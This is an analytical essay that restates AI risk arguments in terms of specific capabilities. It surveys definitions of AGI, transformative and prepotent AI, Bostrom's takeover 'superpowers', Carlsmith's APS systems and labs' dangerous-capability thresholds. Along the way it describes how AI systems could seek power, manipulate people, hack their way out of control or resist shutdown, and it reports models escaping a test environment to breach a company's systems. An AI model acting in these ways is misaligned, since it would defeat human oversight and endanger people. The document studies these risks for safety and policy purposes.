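# AI risk arguments restated in terms of specific dangerous capabilities

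## The standard arguments and where general intelligence enters them

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, take power from people, or help someone cause mass harm. They usually describe the danger in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI most commonly means AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Both terms describe levels of overall ability. They don't specify what a dangerous system would do, such as breaking into a computer network or talking an official into a bad decision, or whether it would need overall ability to do those things.

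The best-known argument concerns takeover, meaning that AI systems acquire power over humanity against its will. Versions differ in detail, but most of them reduce to four premises:

1. People will build systems with general intelligence.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that conflict with human aims, and a reason to seek power.
3. People will not correct the fault before it becomes irreversible.
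4. Such systems would succeed in taking power.

Premise 2 has two parts, that aims can conflict and that a system has reason to seek power. Aims can conflict because developers train a modern system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. The reason to seek power comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. A system that aims to raise a factory's output and a system that aims to prove theorems can both use more computers, and neither can pursue its aim after it is switched off.

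People normally notice when software misbehaves and repair it, so the argument needs premise 3 to provide a case in which the first serious misbehaviour also removes the chance of repair. Premise 4 takes the argument from a motive to an outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, dispute this premise.

Only premise 1 mentions general intelligence, but the other three depend on it because all four must be true of the same systems. By definition, a generally intelligent system has whatever abilities the later steps require. This keeps the argument short and lets people make it without specifying those abilities.

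Two other arguments are shorter still.

- **Misuse.** AI will give people expert help with acts such as making a pathogen or disabling a power grid. Some of them will want to do it, and will succeed where they would otherwise have failed.
- **Passive loss of control.** People will hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better or more cheaply. Eventually human oversight will stop working, although no system ever worked against it.

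*AGI*, an explainer by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats loss of control as a range from this kind of passive surrender to the active undermining of human control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a similar division. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, it covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including risks to human autonomy). The report keeps the word "general" in its subject, "general-purpose AI", but that class includes existing products, so its threshold is already much lower than AGI.

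### What the words pick out

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He applied it to systems that could replace a human brain in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition required a system to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was created, a requirement that many later definitions drop.

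Later definitions differ even more. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in private that AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially serious gap. ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests for AI, considers only learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

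Different systems could satisfy each of these definitions. A fleet of specialised programs that together outperformed people at most paid work could meet the wording of OpenAI's charter, although no program in it could learn a new job. A system that knew very little but could learn any skill as efficiently as a person would be AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but at first it would fail both OpenAI's test and that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A model with no lasting memory might still meet the definition based on earning $100 billion.

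"Human-level" does not solve the problem, because it matters which humans are meant. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An earlier Google DeepMind framework used the much harder standard of skilled people. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers do not hire at random either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "human-level" as a sociological comparison that cannot define anything, because people vary so much in schooling, culture and access to tools.

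OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave people a real case to apply the definitions to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). ARC Prize gave Astra a nearly perfect score but declined to call it AGI.

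Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already concluded in February, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that existing models qualified as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports two other views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, whereas the researcher Joscha Bach holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. So the same technology has been AGI for years, became AGI in September, or is not AGI yet, depending on whose view one accepts. Very little of this disagreement is about what Astra can do.

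Superintelligence is somewhat clearer, because Bostrom's definition requires both a very high level of ability and that level in nearly every domain. Musser's examples show that a system can have one without the other, since a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. But usage has become less precise here as well, and Agüera y Arcas remarks that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

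### Three senses of generality

Some of the confusion comes from the word "general". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. These include the variety of tasks a system performs, its success on data absent from its training, and its having a "general" internal representation. Three senses matter for the risk arguments, and a system can have any one of them without the other two.

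**Breadth** is performing many different kinds of task well. An early example is Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that used a single network to play video games, caption images and move a robot arm. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that some people call such systems AGI because of their breadth. But DeepMind trained Gato on examples of each kind of task, and breadth can come entirely from such training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the general argument, made by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, that a benchmark measures skill and that enough training data can produce skill without any capacity for general reasoning.

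**Learning ability** is the ability to pick up new kinds of task as they arise. ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-3, is designed to isolate it. The player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. To set a baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. At its highest setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. Its best score was 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes. Astra is also broad, but the test doesn't require breadth. A program that mastered every such game and could do nothing else would have a good deal of learning ability and almost no breadth.

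**A connected world model** is a single model that links many domains and can be used to plan in any of them. Suppose a government had a planning program with a fixed model of its country's ports, fuel supply, hospitals and voters. The program could predict that a dock strike will leave hospital generators without fuel in nine days, and that the shortage will make the government lose an election. It would do only one kind of task and could never learn another, but it would predict consequences across domains that a broad collection of separate skills would miss.

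Tests for world models often require less than this. Chen and colleagues require only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances differed, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. A system could pass that test in both chess and chemistry without any link between the two. Another reader, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence requires the transfer of knowledge across domains, which is closer to what "connected" means. Astra's game results don't settle whether its models are connected. When ARC Prize's testers let it write code, it built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included one solver for the maze, another for combat and a third for patrols. Each tool is a small model of a narrow problem, and a high score does not require the models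 to be connected.

The takeover argument may use all three senses of general intelligence. Premise 2, on the motive to seek power, seems to depend on a connected world model, because a system has to connect its task with things outside the task before it can see that power would help. A chess engine has an aim of sorts but doesn't seek money, because nothing in its model of the board represents money. Premise 3 depends on learning ability if the worry is that a system will cope with situations in which its developers never tested it. Premise 4 depends on breadth if taking power requires many different skills. These are guesses about what each premise requires, and a specific version of the argument might require less.

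### Restating a premise

One reason to look for such versions is that people are unlikely to agree on the terms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term makes people believe they share a goal when they do not, and they ask researchers to use highly specific language instead. They are writing about AGI as a research goal, but the same problem affects arguments about risk, because two people can both accept that AGI would be dangerous while one has the fleet of specialised programs in mind and the other has the fast learner. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains that more evidence will not settle what counts as AGI, because whether it must do physical work, or whether economic value should decide, depends on what people think is worth building.

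The other motive is that a vague or distant threshold makes the risk easy to dismiss. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies avoid accountability. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, blames broken metaphors for both the panic over rogue machines and the utopian hype, writing after President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". These criticisms of the vocabulary are fair, but they do not apply to a claim such as "this model can break into well-protected networks", which is true or false whatever the model is called.

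Accepting a definition of AGI can also lead readers to dismiss the risk. Someone who learns that GPT-5 scored 57% may conclude that the danger is still some way off, although a gap in long-term memory is weak evidence of how well a model writes malicious code. Someone who accepts that AGI arrived years ago may conclude that the danger has passed. METR notes that the risks it lists could also come from systems short of AGI, to a lesser degree. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI whose hacking skills alone make it practically impossible to shut down.

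Restating an argument means replacing "general intelligence" in a premise with specific abilities or effects, then checking whether the premise is still credible and whether the conclusion still follows. The replacement can be an effect on the world, as with transformative AI, or a short list of properties, as with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's APS systems. Often it is a capability profile, which lists the abilities of a system or group of systems and the level of each.

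We can apply the check to Premise 1 by replacing "systems with general intelligence" with a single ability. The premise then says that people will build systems that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is credible and hardly a forecast any more. OpenAI has placed Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and Axios describes that level in almost the same terms as the restated premise. In July 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

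However, the conclusion no longer follows. The argument has established only that these systems are good at hacking, which is not enough to support premise 4, because the ability to break into computers is some way short of power over humanity. Premise 2 is also in doubt, since a system can be skilled at finding flaws without having any aims of its own. The restated premise 1 is much easier to defend than the original, but the later premises now need support that the word "general" used to provide.

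Adding abilities to the profile buys some of that support back. The exchange is easiest to see if the argument is written as a product of probabilities, with C for the capability profile in premise 1:

P(takeover by systems with C) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Adding capabilities to C can lower the first factor but cannot raise it, because every system with the longer list also has the shorter one. It will usually raise the last factor, because a system that can also persuade people and plan a campaign has more ways to succeed. If the list grows to cover every human ability, it describes AGI, and restating the argument has achieved nothing. The useful profile is the shortest one for which premises 2, 3 and 4 still hold.

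For systems of late 2026, the first factor weakens the argument only slightly, even when the list is fairly long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and Axios also reports circuit-board layout and a draft tax return. Frontier systems are already broad, so the remaining question is which premises depend on that breadth.

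## Defining AI by its effects: transformative AI and prepotent AI

The most direct way to take breadth out of premise 1 is to say what AI does to the world and leave open how it does it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which AI developments mattered most. The post introduces "transformative AI" and defines it twice. In the rough definition, it is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. In the detailed definition, it is anything that fits at least one of three descriptions:

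1. AI systems that could do, without human help, everything scientists would have to do to develop another technology, where that technology eventually gets wide credit as the most significant driver of such a transition.
2. AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages.
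3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that advances far enough to become the most significant driver of such a transition itself.

Meeting the description based on jobs requires a broad range of skills, because no small set covers most of the world's work, but a thousand specialised programs could provide that range together. The description based on science requires less breadth. The AI would have to read a field's literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, but it could be useless at everything else. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up a few important sciences while remaining limited in other areas. Such AI would probably need to be able to learn, because research consists of problems that nobody has solved yet. Surveillance may require neither breadth nor learning ability. Karnofsky's example is AI that reduces the labour of interpreting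 large amounts of data, which is one kind of task repeated on an enormous scale.

The detailed definition is only partly about effects. Under one of its three descriptions, systems that could do most jobs would count as transformative even if nobody deployed them. The other two include an actual transition, and people may not agree on what caused it until decades later. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other, though AI that fits the detailed one would probably fit the rough one too.

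### How large a change

Muehlhauser (2019) says in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the rough definition of the term pictured too small a change. The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much more modest change than the definition intends. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

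Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the ambiguity of "transformative AI" by dividing the term into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could cause such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
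- **Transformative AI** could cause it in most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- **Radically transformative AI** could also change the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore radically transformative on this scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought existing AI could already reach the narrow level if people used it more widely, for example in surveillance or swarms of armed drones.

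With these levels, a forecaster must still judge what counts as equal to the industrial revolution. The world economy grew no more than about threefold between 1760 and 1840 and more than tenfold between 1940 and 2020, so one could argue that computers already qualify. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, uses a numerical threshold instead. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3%, would bring growth to 20–30% a year, the threshold that Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* attributes to Cotra. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in just under four years.

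Cotra's definition covers software that would have this effect if people used it wherever it was profitable, so the software would still be transformative if a government banned it. The definition doesn't require a single broad system either. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra allowed for "a software program or set of software programs". But a growth threshold leaves out some of what Karnofsky wanted to include. A surveillance system that kept one political order in place for centuries could be as momentous as the industrial revolution without raising growth.

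### Prepotent AI

A technology can transform the world for the better, or remain under human control while it does so. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a path on which AI first improves people's understanding of their own strategic situation, so that they can avoid major unforced errors. A risk argument needs a narrower category, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, supply one. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

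- The transformation is at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse it, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

A "system" here is any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same makers. A system can become prepotent after it is deployed. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a company's AI system lacks a key ability until it learns of an algorithm that another group has published.

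Critch and Krueger suggest three capabilities that might each be enough for prepotence. The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering. A system with this capability might build prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until humans could not contend with it, just as other animals cannot contend with human industry. The second is replication speed, a system's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. The third is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. As a precedent, they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's highly influential words during a time of geopolitical unrest.

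They illustrate replication speed with a biological virus, which can kill a large animal as a side effect of taking apart its cells to make more viruses. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to solve a problem in a single domain, overwhelming or getting around the immune system.

The analogy shows that a process can be destructive without being broadly capable, but it is weaker evidence about software. A virus needs little machinery of its own because evolution has fitted it to its host's cells, which do the copying. Computers also give a program the means to copy itself, but to consume the Earth's resources, the program would have to run things like mines, power stations and chip factories, or get people to run them for it. That takes much more than copying. Technological autonomy would provide those abilities, but a system that outperforms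 all the world's top engineers together must be broadly capable within science and industry. The breadth needed for social acumen is somewhere in between. It might require only language and a good model of politics, but a model that can predict how a whole nation will respond probably has to connect knowledge from several domains.

Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because its definition requires abilities that a system would not need to threaten human survival. They prefer smaller sets of capabilities that present "minimum viable existential risks". They also avoid assuming rational agency. In their view, Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable, including instrumental convergence, seem to assume that the system behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing its goals. Viruses and economies have no goals in that sense. If something can be unstoppable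 without goals, an argument about human extinction does not need premise 2, that systems will have conflicting aims and a reason to seek power.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a good reason to doubt this. A system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it reached an existential scale. Critch and Krueger's examples suggest that they might fail because a process spreads too fast for people to respond, or because it has no single owner who can shut it down. Whether the argument needs premise 2 depends on whether speed or scattered ownership can protect a system as well as active resistance could.

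### From prepotent to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, in roughly Karnofsky's sense, and unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI. Deploying unsurvivable AI, which Critch and Krueger also call "misaligned prepotent AI", would bring about conditions in which the human species could not survive. People have less control at each level. They may still be able to reverse the effects of a transformative system, but they can at most steer those of a prepotent one, and with an unsurvivable one they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

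Critch and Krueger expect the last stage because of what they call the human fragility argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill us, just as most planets would. A prepotent system changes the Earth globally and nobody can stop it, so unless people work to make it safe, it will probably move the Earth into one of those states.

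The comparison with a planet picked at random is the argument's weak point, because nobody picks AI systems at random. Developers build them for human customers, in an economy that already depends on keeping people alive, so survivable outcomes might be much more likely than a count of possible outcomes suggests. Critch and Krueger partly anticipate this objection. They say the risk depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and that nobody can say how much would be enough without a rigorous theory of human safety.

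Because this definition sets the threshold for misalignment at survival, even AI systems that took over and ruled a healthy human population against its will would not count as misaligned, though they could be prepotent.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases, treating electricity as if it were an AI technology.

| Case | Level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale | Could all humans together stop it? | Prepotent? |
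|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Transformative | Yes, at a terrible cost | No |
| National surveillance system | Narrowly transformative | Yes, because "all humans" includes its operators | No |
| Self-copying program | Narrowly transformative at most, if it only occupies computers | Perhaps not | Only if it also gains control of physical resources |
| Economy of AI services that nobody can switch off | Radically transformative | Depends on why nobody can | Depends on the same thing |

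Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count electricity as practically irreversible because removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Electricity does not meet Critch and Krueger's stricter condition, because people could shut down every power station if they all agreed to. "We cannot switch it off" may mean either that we are unable to or that doing so would cause unacceptable harm, and an argument that confuses the two will exaggerate the danger.

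Karnofsky says a leap in surveillance might or might not count as transformative, depending on how events played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class it as narrowly transformative, but concede that it could have much wider effects if it led to robust authoritarianism. It would not be prepotent, however long it lasted, because the officials who run it could turn it off. For the same reason, prepotence excludes most deliberate misuse, in which the danger comes from people who remain in control of the technology. An argument about misuse that starts from AI's effects therefore has to use the concept of transformative AI or name a specific harm.

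A self-copying program might be impossible to remove from every computer and still fall far short of prepotence. A prepotent AI must be unstoppable and also have an impact on the scale of humanity's own, and a program confined to computers has little direct effect on the Earth. It could do indirect damage by disabling the machines that run hospitals and food distribution. People could respond by building uninfected machines, and the outcome would depend on whether they could build them faster than the program spread.

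Critch and Krueger discuss a version of the economy of AI services in which autonomous corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without humans. People then lose their influence over the corporations because they have nothing to trade that the corporations need. The economy could be prepotent even though no one developed it as a whole and no single corporation in it is prepotent. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch described competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk.

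Whether such an economy is prepotent depends on what stops people from switching it off. If they can't switch it off because they would starve, it resembles electricity. If no single authority has the power to switch it off, as with the internet, humanity could still do so by acting together, and the economy fails the second condition. It is prepotent only if it would survive a united attempt to shut it down. The definition therefore fits coordination failures poorly, because in those cases people could stop a process together but never do. Critch and Krueger mention, but do not focus on, AI that leads to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point.

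### Objections to defining AI by its effects

Carlsmith declines to use transformative AI as a premise because a transformation that disempowers everyone is "the result, not the cause". Suppose that C, the capability profile in premise 1 of the previous section's product of probabilities, is defined as "able to take power whatever people do". Then premise 4, that the systems would succeed, is true by definition and has probability 1. The doubt about whether any system could succeed moves to premise 1, because a sceptic who used to reject premise 4 will now deny that anyone can build systems with C.

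This objection applies fully only when the premise and the conclusion describe the same effect. Cotra's definition describes rapid growth, which is different from takeover but could help cause it. An economy that doubled every four years would give people less time to notice and correct a fault, which is relevant to premise 3. It would not give any system a motive to seek power, so premise 2 would need separate support. The definitions are also useful outside arguments of this kind. Open Philanthropy wanted a rough date for transformative AI to help it choose between causes, and for that purpose the size of the effect matters more than how it comes about.

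Prepotence is more vulnerable to the charge of circularity, because whether AI could be "unstoppable to humanity" is a large part of what sceptics dispute. Critch and Krueger could reply that a definition doesn't imply that anything satisfies it. "Poisonous" means able to kill or harm, but calling a particular mushroom poisonous isn't circular if someone has tested it. The reasoning is circular only if someone argues that AI will be unstoppable because prepotent AI is unstoppable by definition. Critch and Krueger's stated aim is to organise research directions and types of failure, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to show that an existential catastrophe is likely.

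Another practical objection is that nobody can observe a system's effects before deploying it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by a technology's "potential" for this reason, but judging potential still means assessing the technology's abilities. Critch and Krueger list unrecognised prepotence as a separate type of risk and call for a scientific theory that could detect it. Even after deployment, it may take a long time for the effects to become clear. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened.

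The problem is most serious in law. Some proposed bans define AGI as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, argues from a lawyer's perspective that a rule defined only by that outcome cannot apply until extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) had suggested that a ban might be workable even though AGI is hard to define, and courts routinely apply vague definitions. Hernandez answers that society can recover from a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not from a comparable mistake about extinction. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law.

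Hernandez proposes regulating the precursors of the harm instead. Nuclear controls use specific thresholds rather than referring to "weapons that might end humanity". These thresholds include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Hernandez suggests autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as possible counterparts for AI, but stresses that these are only illustrations.

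A precise legal threshold can still fail to serve its purpose. According to Keep the Future Human, a set of policy proposals, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required registration of models above 10^26 FLOP (computing operations). Regulators can measure computation in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". A law might name extinction as the harm it aims to prevent, but it would still have to use abilities or other measurable precursors to define when it applies.

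Carlsmith allows that one can talk directly about AI systems that cause a catastrophe, without mentioning agency or objectives, but asks why anyone should expect systems to behave that way. A risk argument based on an AI system's effects must therefore also explain which abilities produce those effects, by what steps, and why people don't interrupt them. Economists have provided part of this explanation for rapid growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which fully automated production dramatically raises growth because machines can make more machines, and automated research lets the machines improve as well. For social acumen, Critch and Krueger offer one historical precedent but don't explain how a system would bring several rival governments under its influence before any of them reacted. Karnofsky later proposed a more specific mechanism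 for transformative AI called PASTA, which is AI that automates essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

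## Defining AI by a set of capabilities

A definition based on effects leaves open which abilities would produce the effect, and a capability profile lists them. Bostrom drew up the best-known profile in *Superintelligence* (2014), where one chapter considers which abilities would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. Katja Grace's reading guide to that chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers":

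- **Intelligence amplification**, for improving its own intelligence.
- **Strategising**, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation**, for escaping human control, winning support and influencing what people do.
- **Hacking**, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping control.
- **Technology research**, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
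- **Economic productivity**, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which requires far more than beating the best human expert. Two rival systems could not both have the hacking superpower, because each would have to be substantially better at hacking than the rest of the world combined, including the other system. A system could also lose a superpower without getting any worse if the rest of the world caught up.

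A system would not have to start with all six. One with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills, for example, and one that was good at making money could pay researchers to improve it. This makes premise 1 easier to defend, since people need only build a system with one suitable superpower. But a system that acquires the others before it tries to take power is broad by then, so this version of the argument still requires breadth, only at a later stage.

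Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that a system with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as worrying as a superintelligence, and calls those abilities "crucial capabilities". According to Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. Critics sometimes object that worrying about superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many dimensions. Sotala replies that a system only has to excel in the dimensions that matter for the harm.

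Sotala's main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Bostrom's list is about gaining control, whereas Sotala's is about doing major damage. A system that designed a pathogen might kill a great many people without gaining power over the survivors. Sotala therefore distinguishes a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough of an advantage to dominate the world, from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, such as ten million deaths, so whether a capability profile is dangerous enough depends on the outcome in question.

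### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith says an APS system must have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The first is a list of skills, and the other two are conditions on how the system uses them.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system needs to excel at only some such tasks, but it must be able to automate those almost fully. Defining capabilities by the power they give also helps with an objection that the computer scientist Ernest Davis made to Bostrom. Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and suggested that a supercomputer might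 be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith's condition excludes a system whose intelligence brings it no power.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Carlsmith's central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also meets the definition, as do various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understands them, but thermostats and forest fires do not. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is an unclear case because its long and flexible strategies may not come from anything like representing their consequences. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet the definition unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own.

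A system can meet this condition with objectives that are short-term, vary with circumstances, or exist only after someone assigns a task. It does not have to keep learning after training, and it can qualify even if it can only answer questions.

A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, since they seem to plan with route maps and short-term predictions of traffic. A language model could answer every question about power correctly and still lack strategic awareness if it didn't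 use that knowledge in planning.

The APS definition drops two of the three senses of generality. It requires only enough breadth to gain significant power, and only as much learning ability as the chosen tasks demand. However, its strategic awareness condition comes close to requiring the third sense, a connected world model.

An APS system can consist of several programs. Carlsmith allows many smaller systems to have advanced capabilities jointly, and allows agentic planning to arise from interacting parts that do not plan themselves. A company might therefore assemble an APS system from separate programs without training one. But the parts have to work together. A hacking program, a planning program and a model of world politics would not qualify if three firms ran them separately, even if the programs had all the required abilities between them.

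### Lists for testing

AI developers need lists of dangerous capabilities to test a model for before releasing it. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, gave an influential list of nine: cyber offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, awareness of the model's own situation, and spreading copies of itself.

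Companies have since turned some of these headings into thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" means a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" means it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons.

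| Area | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | Significantly helps people with basic training; or, for novel weapons, replaces scarce world-leading specialists |
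| Cyber attack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress |
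| Misaligned systems | No threshold yet | No threshold yet | Has moderate autonomy and skill at subterfuge, extensive access, and users who rely on it heavily |

These thresholds cover harms well short of takeover. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds only for abilities it can measure and for which it can identify a route to severe harm, so an ability's absence from the table is weak evidence that the ability is safe. Persuasion appears in Bostrom's, Sotala's, Carlsmith's and Shevlane's lists but not in OpenAI's table. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other policies, such as restrictions on using the company's tools for political campaigning.

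Specific wording can still be ambiguous. Readers of Anthropic's policy pointed out that doubling the rate of AI progress could mean doubling the improvement in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the former. In February the company had also concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier threshold for AI research, while conceding that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Still, Anthropic settled the question about doubling within weeks by revising its definition, while no one has yet settled the definition of "AGI".

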